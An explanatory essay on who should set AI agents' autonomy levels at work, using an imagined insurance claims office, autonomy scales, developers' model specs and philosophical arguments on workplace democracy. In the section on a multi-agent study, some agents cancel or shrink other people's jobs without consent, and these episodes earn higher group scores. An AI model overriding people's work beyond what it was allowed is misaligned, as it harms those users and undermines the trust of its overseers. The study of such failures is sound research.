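# Should workers decide how much autonomy AI agents have in their workplace?

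## What autonomy levels are and who can set them

An AI agent is an AI system that carries out multi-step tasks with software tools on someone's behalf. For example, a chatbot answers a question about a form, while an agent opens the form, fills it in and sends it. Someone has to set the agent's autonomy level, which is how much it may do before a person must direct, approve or check it. Levels range from asking before every step to acting alone. The dispute is over who should choose the level: the employer who pays for the agent, the person who uses it, or everyone at the workplace whom its actions affect.

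The word "agent" has no agreed meaning. *Defining AI Agents* (Lassiter and Bent, 2026) traces the confusion back to the 1970s and finds that it persists at the leading AI companies. OpenAI defines agents as "systems that independently accomplish tasks on your behalf", while Anthropic's definition depends on whether the language model itself directs the process and picks the tools. The difference matters little in the workplace, because a system that reads a document, checks a record and issues a payment would count as an agent under both definitions.

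People easily confuse autonomy with skill. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) defines autonomy as the extent to which an agent "is designed to operate without user involvement", so a very capable agent has low autonomy if it must consult its user before each action. The paper also separates autonomy from what it calls agency, which depends largely on the tools an agent can use. An agent that has only a calculator but runs all day in the background unsupervised has high autonomy and little agency. On this view, the level of autonomy is a design decision, which someone still has to make even as better models widen the range of levels that will work.

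### The insurance office

An insurance office might use an AI agent to settle household claims. When a customer reports a burst pipe, the agent checks the photographs and the plumber's invoice against the policy, calculates a sum, and pays or refuses the claim. Claims handlers use the agent, and it makes the transfers that payment clerks used to key in. Call-centre staff don't use it, but they answer calls from customers asking why their claims failed. If the agent also books inspections, it directs the work of the loss adjusters who carry them out.

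All of these people are affected workers, meaning that they use the agent, lose tasks to it, take orders from it, or must act on or explain what it does. Only the handlers are users, and much of the technical literature has no term for the others. Feng and colleagues define the user as whoever issues the initial request, which may be another AI agent. A scale based on the user's role therefore does not cover the payment clerk or the call centre staff.

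The office is invented, but insurers already run systems like it. Allianz processed 49.7% of its pet insurance claims in Germany fully automatically in 2025, according to its *For People. For Pets. For Trust*. Allianz's *When the storm clears, so should the claim queue* describes Project Nemo, which passes simple claims through seven specialised agents for tasks from coverage checks to fraud detection, but leaves the final payout decision to a person. Allianz has therefore set two quite different levels of autonomy for small, routine claims, although the schemes cover different products and aren't a controlled comparison. At ManyPets, a pet insurer, an agent assesses every claim and 55% involve no human, according to Insurance Post's *ManyPets sends all claims through AI agent*.

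### Five levels, named by the user's role

Autonomy scales are older than AI agents. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026), a scheme for sorting companies' in-house agents by risk, traces them to Sheridan and Verplank's ten-level scale for the remote control of undersea equipment, and links that scale to the car industry's levels for self-driving. Feng and colleagues define five levels, L1 to L5, each named after what the user still has to do.

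At L1 the user is the *operator*. The handler decides what to look at and in what order, and the agent fetches a policy clause or adds up an invoice when she asks. It takes only actions she has requested or approved. At L2 she is a *collaborator*. She and the agent plan the claim together and divide the work, and each can see the other's progress. She can edit the agent's part or take it over at any time.

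At L3 she is a *consultant*. The agent does most of the planning and work, and asks for her expertise and preferences, such as whether the damage looks older than the customer claims. She can request changes but may not be able to take the claim back and handle it herself. At L4 she is an *approver*, and the agent contacts her only when it is stuck, needs a password, or is about to do something consequential. She may be able to specify in advance when it must contact her, for example before any payment above a certain sum. An L3 agent might ask her what a fair settlement would take into account, whereas an L4 agent would ask her to approve or reject a specific figure. At L5 she is an *observer*, who can read a log and shut everything off with an emergency switch.

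L4 and L5 can differ less in practice than their definitions suggest. A handler who clicks "approve" two hundred times a day, for example, is an approver in name only. Feng and colleagues list "meaningless rubber stamping" among the unsolved problems of L4 and point out that an agent that needs only a simple approval to do something risky is about as risky as one that needs none.

In this scheme, the "operator" is the person doing the work with the agent's help, but AI companies commonly use the word for the business that deploys a model and sets its standing instructions. By that definition, the insurer is the operator in the insurance office, and the handler is a user.

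### The Human Agency Scale

A second scale, the Human Agency Scale (HAS), rates how much human involvement a task calls for. *Future of Work with AI Agents* (Shao, Zope and colleagues, 2025) introduced the scale and surveyed 1,500 US workers about the tasks in their own occupations. Unlike on the first scale, higher numbers mean more human involvement, from H1 (none) to H5 (essential throughout).

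| Human involvement | Role of the user, Feng and colleagues | Human Agency Scale, Shao and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Most | L1, operator | H5: the agent "cannot function without continuous human involvement" |
| | L2, collaborator | H4: the agent "requires human input to successfully complete the task" |
| | L3, consultant | H3: agent and human "form equal partnership, outperforming either alone" |
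| | L4, approver | H2: the agent "needs minimal human input for optimal performance" |
| Least | L5, observer | H1: the agent "handles the task entirely on its own" |

The rows match only roughly. H3, an equal partnership, sounds more like Feng's collaborator than the consultant in the same row. The scales also measure different things, since an L-number describes how somebody has set up an agent and an H-number describes what a task needs to go well. The burst pipe might be an H1 task, which the agent handles well alone, while the office runs it at L4 because the insurer wants a named person to answer for each payment. A high H-number is not a mark of quality. Shao and colleagues regard H1 and H2 tasks as suited to automation and H3 to H5 tasks to tools that support a person.

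Experiments can at least partly show how much human involvement a task needs. Feng and colleagues propose a test in which the agent first attempts the work with no help. If it falls short of a set standard, it tries again with a person on standby who gives only approvals and rejections, then advice as well, and so on until it passes. This identifies the least human involvement the agent needs to meet the standard. They would use the result to assign the agent's autonomy level, which is in tension with their own claim that the level is a choice separate from capability. An office could use the test to learn how much autonomy it could give an agent, but it would still have to decide how much to give, and it might have good reasons to give much less.

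### Four places where the level gets fixed

The vendor first decides which autonomy levels the product offers and which one is the default, the setting that applies when nobody chooses another. This choice matters partly because most people never think about it.

The employer sets the agent's autonomy next, by deciding in its policy and software configuration which claims go to the agent, which tools it can use, and what sum triggers a human check. Governments tend to direct their advice at employers. In *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI*, the country's digital ministry, MDDI, tells organisations that deploy agents to limit their autonomy and their access to tools and data, and to define the checkpoints where a person must give approval.

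Users may also be able to set an agent's autonomy themselves, if the employer leaves that choice open. But *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) found that business agents often start work when an email arrives or a database changes, with no person involved while the task runs. A worker in such an office has no setting to adjust, because she doesn't start the task. Users who do have control may not know what they are controlling. Lassiter and Bent cite a study by Shome and colleagues in which people hesitated to give an agent instructions because they could not tell how far it would go.

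Finally, the agent can stop and ask even where its settings would let it continue. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examined half a million completed turns of the company's coding agent, Claude Code. When the agent stopped itself, the most common reason was to offer the user a choice between approaches (35%), while seeking approval for an action accounted for 11%. It asked for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. Because these pauses come out of training, they depend partly on the vendor, and a claims handler has little say in how often they happen. Anthropic's *trustworthy agents* describes training as a balance between an agent that stops at every possible question, which makes it much less useful, and one that never stops and risks misreading what the user wanted.

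Anthropic concludes that autonomy in practice is "co-constructed by the model, the user, and the product", which leaves out the employer. That may be reasonable for a coding tool that a programmer adjusts herself, but in a claims department the employer probably has the most influence. It can lock settings the vendor left open, and the claims handler can choose only among those that remain.

Someone outside the company could also set a limit. Feng and colleagues suggest "autonomy certificates", in which a third party states the highest level at which an agent may run, given its tools and surroundings. A developer would have to renew the certificate whenever either changed. The published version of *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* lists government agencies, nonprofits and companies as possible issuers. It does not list bodies that represent workers, though nothing in the mechanism excludes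 them. A workplace version could cap the autonomy level for a given task and let users choose any level up to that cap. The cap would also need renewing when the agent changed, because a level that suited an agent that only read claims may not suit it once it can release money.

### How much say, and whose

"Giving workers a say" covers arrangements with very little in common. From weakest to strongest, they are:

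1. *Information.* The insurer tells staff that the agent will move from L3 to L4 in March. They can prepare for it.
2. *Consultation.* The insurer must hear the staff before it decides, but has no duty to agree with them. A good argument may change the plan, and a good argument may also go in a drawer.
3. *Joint decision.* The insurer cannot change the level until worker representatives agree, or until some agreed procedure, such as arbitration, breaks the deadlock. Where the law gives representatives this right, it is called codetermination.
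4. *Veto.* The workers can refuse, and no arbitrator can overrule them.
5. *Sole decision.* The workers set the level themselves and the insurer must live with it.

The ranking depends on the agent's starting autonomy level. A veto over increases is powerful in an office that still runs its agent at L1, but nearly useless in one that introduced its agent at L5, because workers can only use it to block changes. In the second office, a right to joint decision would be more useful if it let workers propose a lower level. Workers might also have different rights over different actions, such as a veto over automatic refusals but only a right to information about automatic payments.

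Any of these rights can belong to individuals or to a group. Individual choice means each handler sets the level on her own screen. One might run the agent at L4 and clear her queue by lunch, while another keeps it at L2 because she likes to read the file. Collective choice means one rule for everybody. Workers might set it by a vote, through a works council (a body elected by a workplace's employees, with legal rights towards the employer), or in a collective agreement (a binding contract between a union and an employer).

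Individual choice allows for differences between people, but it has two weaknesses here. The handler at L4 may settle twice as many claims as her colleague at L2, and once a manager notices, the colleague will soon lose the freedom to stay there. The more basic weakness is that only users have a setting to change. The payment clerk and the call-centre worker don't, so short of leaving, they can have influence only collectively. Collective choice can include them, but it also binds the handler who disagreed. A cap combines the two by setting a common maximum and letting individuals choose within it.

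### The level is a separate question from whether to have the agent

A worker's preference about an agent's autonomy level does not reveal whether she wants the agent used at all. She can welcome an agent and want it to have little autonomy. She can also dislike the idea of using one but, if it must be used, prefer that it run alone so that she doesn't have to handle approval prompts, which are requests to allow or refuse one action before the agent takes it.

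The difference matters in practice. The payment clerks lose their task once the agent can make transfers, whether a handler approves each one at L4 or only reads the log at L5. Even a binding vote on the level therefore offers them almost nothing, because their concern is whether the agent gets the payment tool. Call-centre staff might not object to the agent itself, but the level matters to them because it determines whether a human looks at a refusal. If nobody has, they have no colleague to ask for the reason.

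Shao and colleagues surveyed workers separately about what they wanted and what a task needed. They asked how much workers would want an AI system to do a task for them if it could do it completely. Before answering, respondents considered how much they enjoyed the task and how worried they were about losing their job. For the HAS question, respondents had to suppose that an AI system *was* assisting and say how much collaboration would be needed "to complete this task effectively". They first considered the physical action, uncertainty and high stakes, expertise, and dealings with other people that the task involved. Respondents who wanted no agent at all still had to pick a number from one to five.

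The paper reports the answers as the level of involvement that workers want, but the wording of the question is closer to a request for their professional judgement about what the work requires. A handler who answers H4 for burst pipes may mean that she wants to stay involved, or that the agent gets water damage wrong. Her employer could fix the errors by buying a better agent, but that would not remove a wish to stay involved.

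## Whose intent a workplace agent follows

A claims handler in an insurance office wants to approve each refusal before the AI agent sends it, but her employer has told the agent to decide alone. Which instruction the agent follows depends largely on the company that trained its model, because the big AI developers write down whose instructions take priority and train their models accordingly.

A *principal* is a party whose instructions an agent should follow. OpenAI and Anthropic both in effect treat the employer and the handler as principals and rank the employer higher. The call-centre worker who has to explain the refusal to an angry customer is not a principal under either company's rules.

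### OpenAI's chain of command

OpenAI's rules are in its Model Spec, which ranks instructions by their source in a "chain of command". The edition that OpenAI (2025) published in October 2025 has five levels:

1. *Root:* rules in the Model Spec that nobody can override, most of them prohibitions.
2. *System:* further OpenAI rules, which the company can vary by product or by the user's age.
3. *Developer:* instructions from the business that builds an application on the model.
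4. *User:* requests from the person using the application.
5. *Guideline:* defaults that give way even to hints in the context.

When two instructions conflict, the agent follows the one from the higher level, or the later one if both come from the same level. Text that the agent merely reads, such as an email or a web page, has no authority unless a higher-level instruction gives it some. In the insurance office, the "developer" is the insurer or a software firm the insurer hired to build the claims system.

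OpenAI published the current edition of its Model Spec on 29 October 2026. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* presents it as a reorganisation around five values, including faithfulness to human intent. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) reports whose intent the company means: OpenAI sets the boundaries, developers direct applications within them, and users direct the model's work subject to both. In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, Mowshowitz (2026) compared the new edition with the old text and found the chain of command "fundamentally unchanged".

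The handler's request is a user instruction that conflicts with a developer instruction, so the agent should send the refusals without her. The agent would follow her request if the insurer had left the point open, for example by telling it only to "settle routine claims quickly." That instruction doesn't mention refusals, and the Model Spec tells the model to consider an instruction's purpose as well as its wording, and to ask when the purpose is unclear. An employer who wants to exclude the handler therefore has to say so fairly plainly.

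One rule in the 2025 edition looks more promising for her. It requires a "mutually understood scope of autonomy" between the agent and the user, covering which sub-goals the agent may pursue, what it may spend or access, and when it must pause for approval. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* liken this to a consultant working under a scope of work for a client. Here the client is the insurer, and the handler is the person the consultant deals with on site. The scope can be built into the product and remains subject to the chain of command, so the insurer can still decide that the agent will refuse claims by itself. The handler can expect to know that it does.

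OpenAI's stated reason for giving developers so much latitude also applies poorly to the workplace. In the 2025 edition, it trusts that businesses which impose overly restrictive rules on users "will be less competitive in an open market". A shopper who dislikes a store's chatbot can go to another store, but the handler would have to change jobs to get away from an employer's agent.

### What the employer cannot switch off

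Root rules still protect her to some extent. For example, the employer can't use the agent to break the law, and Mowshowitz notes that the October 2026 edition puts more emphasis on this and on not exposing private personal information. Workers' legal rights could therefore limit what the agent does. If a law required the works council's consent before the agent refused claims on its own, running it without consent would be unlawful. But the agent would rarely know whether the council had agreed. It also wouldn't report the employer, because the 2025 edition forbids the model to act as an enforcer of laws or morality, and names whistleblowing as an example.

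People who never use the agent get less protection. The 2025 edition included a root rule on side effects, under which the model should prefer approaches that disrupt users and "non-users" as little as possible. The October 2026 edition moved side-effect control down to user level, where an explicit instruction can override it. Mowshowitz regrets the move, though he cites an AI model's assessment that it changes little in practice. Care, one of the five new values, includes attention to the circumstances of those affected, so the call-centre worker may get some consideration, but she can't instruct the agent.

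### Anthropic's three principals

Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* describes the values and behaviour the company wants from its Claude models, and is the final authority for its other guidance and training. It lists three main types of principal: Anthropic, operators and users. Anthropic has the highest authority. Operators, such as the insurer, can adjust Claude's behaviour within Anthropic's limits, and users can adjust it further as far as the operator allows.

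The comparisons Anthropic uses to explain the ranking are odd when applied to an office, because they put the agent in the position of an employee and the actual employee in the position of a customer. Claude should treat an operator roughly as an employee treats a fairly trusted manager, and follow unexplained instructions if there is plausibly a legitimate business reason for them. Unless told otherwise, it should treat a user like a fairly trusted adult member of the public.

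Claude too would refuse claims without asking the handler, because the insurer has an obvious business reason for automating decisions, which is speed. It would reach that result differently, since Anthropic ranks broad safety and ethics above helpfulness to operators and leaves more to the model's judgement than OpenAI does. If the insurer told the agent to refuse valid claims in the hope that customers wouldn't appeal, Claude should decline. But letting software decide honest claims under the policy is an ordinary commercial choice, and the handler's wish to be asked is unlikely to outweigh it.

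The constitution also lists protections that the operator can't take from users. Whatever the employer instructs, Claude should tell users what it can't help with, so they can look for help elsewhere. It should not manipulate them against their interests, deny being an AI to someone who sincerely asks, or help with illegal action against them, such as unauthorised data collection. The employer may restrict what Claude does for its staff but may not turn it against them. So if the handler asks the agent to hold refusals for her and it is going to send them anyway, it should tell her.

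Claude should be honest and considerate towards people who aren't its principals, without representing their interests. Suppose the call-centre worker emails the claims inbox and asks for a written reason with every refusal. Claude should treat her email as information about what she wants, but need not obey it. The payment clerk doesn't write to the agent, so it doesn't get even that information from the clerk.

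The operator can change all this, because Anthropic lets it give different users authority over different matters. The insurer could tell Claude that handlers decide refusals and call-centre staff decide how letters give reasons, and Claude should then follow each group within its own area. OpenAI's chain of command allows much the same, since a developer can instruct the model to defer to particular people. Under either scheme, workers can control the autonomy level if the employer grants them that control, whether by choice or because something outside the software, such as a law or a collective agreement, requires it.

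Both companies concede that their models don't always behave as these documents describe. Both also want models to be careful before actions that are hard to undo, but this may not help the handler much. Money paid to the wrong person is hard to recover, while an insurer can reverse a refusal on appeal. An agent is therefore probably more likely to pause unprompted before a large payment than before the refusals she cares about.

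The handler's best protection may be the developer's usage policy, which binds the business that deploys the model. Anthropic's 2025 usage policy listed insurance claims as a high-risk use and required a qualified professional to review decisions that directly affected individuals before they became final. OpenAI's usage policies of October 2025 likewise prohibited automating high-stakes insurance decisions without human review. Anthropic's *2026 Usage Policy update* (2026) announced clarified requirements for high-risk uses in areas like health and finance, in force since 12 November, so an insurer has to check the current wording. These clauses exist to protect customers, but if one applies to burst-pipe claims, a qualified person must review each refusal, and the handler is the obvious choice.

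### Microsoft's draft and the meaning of "human control"

Microsoft published a draft Humanist AI Code of Conduct for its own models in September 2026. The draft ranks human control above capability, autonomy and finishing a task, according to THE Journal's *Microsoft Drafts AI Code of Conduct, Emphasizes Human Control* (2026). A model must accept shutdown, and must fail at a task rather than work around the rules. Microsoft had not yet used the draft in training, but intends to use a revised version to guide development from 2027.

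This would matter if the office's rules required a handler's approval and no handler was available. The agent would have to leave the claim unsettled, even as the queue grew. It matters much less when the insurer has dropped the approval rule. The insurer's managers are human too, so an agent that refuses claims without a handler's approval on their orders is still under human control. Requiring human control doesn't settle whether the agent should follow the managers or the handlers when they disagree.

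### From instructions to values

All of these rankings assume that an agent should start from what its principals want. In *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment*, the philosopher Iason Gabriel (2020) asks what "want" should mean here and distinguishes several things an agent might be aligned with. These alternatives give different results in the claims office.

*Instructions* are what someone literally tells the agent. The handler and the insurer have given it opposite instructions, so it can't decide whose to follow without a ranking like those above.

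*Intentions* are what the insurer and the handler meant. The insurer may have meant to clear a backlog of small claims, and the handler may have meant to catch refusals based on a misread photograph. An agent that settled clear cases and sent her the doubtful ones might satisfy both. This approach could resolve quite a few workplace conflicts over autonomy, but not one in which the insurer wants her out of the process to save her salary.

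*Preferences* can mean what people's behaviour reveals they want, or what they would want if they were rational and informed. If the handler approves two hundred refusals a day without opening a file, her behaviour suggests that she doesn't want to review them, but it could equally mean that she has no time. Gabriel is wary of revealed preferences because people act on bad information and adapt to poor circumstances. Informed preferences avoid this problem, but someone has to work out what the handler would want if she knew the agent's error rate.

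*Interests* are what is good for a person, whether or not she prefers it. The handler might benefit from keeping her skill at judging claims, even if she would rather click through them. An agent that made her read files for her own good would be paternalistic. Her interests could also conflict with those of the customer waiting for a cheque.

Finally, *values* concern what an individual or a society believes the agent morally ought to do. Gabriel thinks alignment has to include values, because an agent that perfectly serves one person's intentions or interests may harm everyone else. Since people disagree about morality, he looks for fair principles that people with different moral beliefs could accept, rather than asking developers to pick the true moral theory and build it in. He considers three sources for these principles: existing agreement, for example on human rights; the rules people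 would choose behind a "veil of ignorance", without knowing what position they will occupy; and voting or other ways of combining views.

Behind a veil of ignorance, you would choose the office's rule for refusing claims without knowing whether you will be the handler, the call-centre worker, the customer or a shareholder. You might well want a person to review refusals, since a wrong one could leave a customer without the money for a new kitchen. If the agent made fewer mistakes than tired handlers did, you might instead want to let it decide alone and pay for a good appeals team. Owning the software wouldn't settle who is right, but you would need to know how often the agent and the handlers make mistakes before choosing a rule.

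### Claims instead of commands

Gabriel, Manzini, Keeling and colleagues (2024) took the idea further in *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants*, treating alignment as a relation among the assistant, its user, its developer and society. An assistant is misaligned if it disproportionately favours one of them at another's expense, for instance the developer over the user, or the user over society. Because only disproportionate favour counts as misalignment, one party can still have a stronger claim on some questions.

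An employer is hard to place in the four-party account. If the handler is the user, the insurer seems to be on the developer's side, and cutting the handler out of refusals might favour the developer at the user's expense. If the insurer is the user, because the agent works on its behalf, then the handler belongs to "society", along with the payment clerk, the customer and everyone else. The same setting can therefore count as wronging the user if the handler is the user, but as obeying the user if the insurer is. The account was written largely with personal assistants in mind, and an account of workplace agents needs at least a fifth party.

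Two common targets for alignment are following human intentions and being "helpful, honest and harmless". In *A Matter of Principle? AI Alignment as the Fair Treatment of Claims*, Gabriel and Keeling (2025) argue that both give too little guidance when several parties are involved, and that neither adequately addresses the need to justify an AI system's operation to the people it affects. They propose that agents follow principles that come from a fair process and can differ by context.

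This account gives the call-centre worker more than any other here. She has a claim because the agent's refusals affect her work, even if she never types anything to it. The handler may get less than she hoped for, because her wish to approve refusals is one claim among several. A fair process might produce a rule she dislikes, such as human review only for refusals above £1,000.

An employer can reasonably reply that a fair process has already taken place, since parliament passed the labour laws, the staff signed their contracts, and both leave the organisation of work to management. Whether that is enough depends on how freely workers accept those terms and what they are owed, which are questions for moral argument about work, not for a theory of AI alignment. Gabriel and Keeling's account doesn't require the agent itself to weigh everyone's claims case by case, and developers would resist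 such a requirement. OpenAI, for example, describes benefiting humanity as the company's goal, not one it wants its models to pursue autonomously. People would have to weigh the claims beforehand and give the agent the result as an instruction.

### One agent each, or one agent for everyone

An apparently simple solution is to give every worker an agent that follows only her, with as much autonomy as she likes. In *Worse Together*, Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen (2026) tested something close to the first part of this. They built 77 scenarios in which several people's requests compete for one resource, and ran them with up to five recent models. In one arrangement, a single agent, the coordinator, served everybody. In another, each person had a separate agent, and the agents could message each other. In a third, the separate agents could not message each other directly.

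The scenarios came from four settings. Researchers shared a budget for running AI jobs overnight; programmers shared the machines that test code before a release; patients shared a full clinic calendar; and groups of people shared a food order or a booking. The researchers chose tasks that any of the models could handle for one person, so that failures would reflect poor coordination. For Anthropic's two models, the results in three settings were:

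| Setting and measure | Model | One agent for everyone | Separate agents that can talk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared budget: value of finished jobs, as share of the best possible | Opus 5 | 64% | 30% |
| | Sonnet 5 | 32% | 12% |
| Code release: value merged in time, as share of the best possible | Opus 5 | 92% | 81% |
| | Sonnet 5 | 93% | 78% |
| Clinic: urgent patient seen in time and displaced patient rebooked | Opus 5 | 84.3% | 70.5% |
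| | Sonnet 5 | 74.2% | 65.3% |

In the shared orders and bookings, one person in each group made a special request, such as to pay more so that others could pay less. The coordinator honoured these requests about twice as often as the separate agents did. Without messages, separate agents did far worse on the shared budget, reaching 7% of the best possible value with Opus 5 and 2% with Sonnet 5. But in the clinic, where agents could also read shared patient notes, Opus 5's agents did better without direct messages.

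Office workers will recognise these kinds of failure. On the shared budget, the share of Sonnet 5 agents that did anything at all fell from 66% to 10% as groups grew from four to sixteen. In the group orders, the agent that placed the order had nearly always been sent the special request, but had it in view when ordering only 47–67% of the time. Agents also overrode each other, and at least one edit went against the special request in 65–77% of group episodes, depending on the model.

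Common rules closed much of the gap, and sometimes more than closed it. When every clinic agent got the same three instructions on booking urgent patients, success rose to 95.3% for Opus 5 and 91.8% for Sonnet 5, well above the rate with the coordinator. In the code setting, Opus 5's agents did about as well with a shared order of priority as with an added team leader. In the group orders, blocking checkout until the agent had read its messages turned 73% of failed Opus 5 episodes into successes, compared with 46% when the researchers reran them unchanged.

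The experiment tested separate agents, and nobody in it chose an autonomy level, so it applies to the insurance office only by analogy. The analogy is fairly close when handlers share limited resources, such as a repair firm's free slots or the fraud team's hours. If one handler runs her agent at L4 and another at L2, the first agent could book the last inspection slot while the second handler is still reading the file. Letting each worker choose separately looks risky in such cases, unless the office also has shared rules on priorities and on what an agent must check before it commits. Where claims don't compete for resources, the study gives no reason to stop handlers from choosing for themselves.

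It gives no reason to leave the rules to the employer either. The clinic instructions would presumably have worked just as well if the receptionists had written them. A better group score also isn't always fairer. On the shared budget, the GPT and Qwen agents cancelled or shrank other people's jobs without consent between 3.9 and 7.1 times per episode, while Opus 5 never did. Episodes with such interference usually scored higher than other episodes of the same scenario. If the office judged its agents only by total claims settled, it could reward them for pushing aside the work of whichever handler had asked her agent to wait.

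## Moral arguments for and against worker control

The AI developers' rules allow an insurer to give its staff control over an agent's autonomy level, but do not require it. Whether the insurer owes them that control is a moral question, and a version of it long predates AI agents. In the 1840s, Pierre-Joseph Proudhon wanted workers to choose their own superintendents, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Economic Democracy*, and philosophers still argue about whether workers should help govern the firms that employ them.

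Most of the literature on workplace democracy concerns the whole firm, including its aims, board and mergers. An AI agent's level of autonomy is a much smaller matter. Owners would give up less by sharing control over it, so some objections to workplace democracy are weaker here. But it may also be less worth voting on, which weakens some of the arguments in favour.

### Affected interests

1. People should have a say in decisions that affect their interests.
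2. The agent's autonomy level affects the interests of claims handlers, payment clerks and call-centre staff.
3. So they should have a say in the level.

*The All Affected Interests Principle* (Warren, 2017) traces the principle's appeal to the basic intuition that people without a say in decisions that significantly affect their lives are likely to be at the mercy of forces they can hardly control. The argument also covers workers who never use the agent.

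The principle that everyone affected by a decision should have a say in it also covers many people besides workers. If an insurer's AI agent automatically refuses a claim, a customer with a ruined kitchen has far more at stake than the employee who takes her call. A rival insurer loses business if the agent makes claims cheaper to settle. Robert Goodin's 2007 paper *Enfranchising all affected interests, and its alternatives* is a standard reference for the principle, and his *Democratically Binding* (2011) holds that in an ideal world there need be no limit on who gets a vote. *Participation in the Workplace* (Moriarty, 2010) argues that the case for including suppliers and local residents is at least as strong as the case for including certain employees.

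González-Ricoy and Magaña reply in *The Demos of the Democratic Firm* that being affected by a decision doesn't by itself give someone a right to vote on it. In an example they borrow from Robert Nozick, a man is deeply affected when the woman he hopes to marry marries someone else, but he has no right to a vote on the wedding. They would limit the principle to people whom a decision affects *objectionably*. That would probably exclude the rival insurer, since losing business to a cheaper competitor doesn't wrong it.

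The customer's interests still matter, because a wrongful refusal wrongs her. González-Ricoy and Magaña generally prefer regulation to a vote for people in her position. They argue that each extra group with a vote slows agreement, gives managers another goal to balance, and makes it harder for any one group to hold managers to account. But they are discussing final authority over a firm, and they leave room for advisory committees. An insurer could ask a panel of customers about refusals without giving them a vote.

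Narrowing the principle makes the workers' case harder, though. A clerk who loses a task to better software looks rather like the rival insurer who loses business to a better competitor. It is hard to say that her employer wronged her if it retrains her, but much easier if it dismisses her without notice after twenty years. So we can't use the narrower principle to decide whether she should have a say until we know what employers owe their staff, which is much of what the argument was supposed to establish.

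*The All Affected Principle, and the Weighting of Votes* (Angell and Huseby, 2020) argues that a person's vote should count for more the more the decision affects them. Suppose, in an example adapted from the paper, that a handler, a clerk and a call-centre worker at the insurance office vote on whether handlers may hold refusals, whether large payments stay with the clerk, and whether the agent must give written reasons. Each proposal matters greatly to a different worker and is a slight nuisance to the other two. With equal votes, all three proposals fail by two to one. If the vote of the person with most at stake counts for ten and the others count for one each, all three pass by ten to two, and each worker gets her way on what matters most to her.

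Stakes are hard to measure because everyone has a reason to exaggerate them. Goodin and Tanasoca would give each person the same total voting power to spread over all the decisions that affect her. Angell and Huseby reject this view, objecting that people with little at stake could then outvote people with a lot. In an office, however, a fixed total gives people less reason to exaggerate, because a handler who uses all her voting power on refusals has none left for payments.

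### Workplace authority

1. Employers govern their workers: they give orders and can punish those who disobey.
2. Anyone who governs people owes them a say in how they do it.
3. Setting an agent's autonomy level is part of governing the workers.
4. So the employer owes them a say in the level.

The philosopher Elizabeth Anderson made the best-known recent case for the first two steps in *Liberty, Equality, and Private Government* (2015), the lectures that became her book *Private Government*. She says that government exists wherever some people can give others orders, backed by sanctions, in some part of their lives. A government is *private* when the people under it have no say in how it operates and no standing to demand that their interests count. She thinks this describes most American workplaces, where an employer can usually fire people for any reason or none.

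The economists Armen Alchian and Harold Demsetz denied that employers govern anyone. They argued that telling an employee to type a letter is like telling a grocer to sell you tuna, because either side can end the relationship. Anderson answers that managers have many sanctions short of dismissal, such as demotion, pay cuts, bad shifts and dirtier work. Quitting also differs from firing the boss, because the boss keeps his job.

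In *Little Republics*, González-Ricoy considers four differences that might undermine the comparison between firms and states: states can use physical force, are harder to leave, control more of life, and have final authority. He grants all four to some extent but doesn't think they excuse unchecked power at work. His most persuasive comparison is with towns. People can leave a town fairly easily, and the state can overrule it, but hardly anyone thinks this makes town elections unnecessary.

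He also explains why workers might need a voice as well as legal rights. An employment contract leaves much of the job unspecified, because nobody can foresee every broken machine or absent colleague. Firms are efficient partly because a manager can redirect people without renegotiating their contracts. Rules listing every permissible order would destroy that advantage, whereas a voice for workers leaves the manager free to act but gives him a reason not to abuse that freedom. The argument fits AI agents well, because a handler who joined in 2019 is unlikely to have a contract clause about software sending refusals, and a clause written today might be out of date after the next update.

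The argument is weaker on whether setting an agent's level of autonomy counts as governing workers. It clearly does for loss adjusters if the agent books their inspections, because the level determines whether a person ever looks at the orders they get. Telling a handler to stop reviewing refusals is also an order. But when the insurer gives the agent the payment tool, it hasn't yet ordered the clerk to do anything. The insurer does that later, when it reassigns or dismisses her. The argument therefore supports worker control least in the clerk's case, although she may have the most to lose.

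Even people who accept that employers govern their workers can disagree about the remedy. Anderson lists four ways to protect the governed: exit, the rule of law, substantive rights and voice. An insurer could announce each change in its AI agents' autonomy in advance, apply it evenly and allow appeals without giving workers a vote. Some philosophers, whom the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls workplace republicans, want workers to have only as much voice as it takes to prevent domination. Anderson would go further, and in an interview with the University of Michigan she called Germany's codetermination worth serious consideration.

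### Responsibility

1. Some workers answer for what the agent does.
2. Nobody should have to answer for an outcome without controlling what produces it.
3. The autonomy level largely determines how much control those workers have.
4. So they should control the level.

The situation in the first premise is real. For *From Tool to Agent*, Lee (2026) interviewed workers who were responsible for decisions that AI systems now made. But the conclusion doesn't follow. If responsibility and control should go together, the insurer can either give the handler control over refusals or promise in writing never to discipline her for a refusal she didn't see. With that promise, she may still want control, but she can no longer object that she is blamed for something she couldn't prevent.

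Some workers can't give up responsibility so easily. An engineer who certifies that a flood-damaged house is safe has professional duties that an insurer can't cancel with a memo. The argument entitles her to refuse to certify what she hasn't checked, but not to decide how the agent handles anything else. The call-centre worker has to explain refusals but isn't responsible for them, so she needs to know the reasons and perhaps to have a way to send a doubtful case back.

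More human involvement can worsen the unfairness of blaming workers for decisions they barely control. A claims handler who rubber-stamps an AI agent's refusals has her name on every letter. An insurer might like that arrangement because she takes the blame for the company's mistakes.

### Knowledge

1. Workers know things about where a task goes wrong that managers and vendors don't.
2. A good choice of autonomy level depends on that knowledge.
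3. So workers should have a say in the level.

A claims handler may know that one local plumber always photographs the damage after mopping up, so serious leaks look trivial. Workers without much training can have this sort of knowledge too. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites research in which French refuse collectors improved efficiency by taking part in decisions.

The argument shows only that whoever sets the level of autonomy should have the workers' knowledge. A manager can get it through consultation, by asking workers and recording each case in which they correct the agent. A veto adds no information, and it lets workers block a change when they are mistaken, as they sometimes will be. A claims handler, for example, sees only the claims that reach her desk, and she remembers the absurd refusal but not the thousand sensible ones. A manager with the full records can work out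 the error rate.

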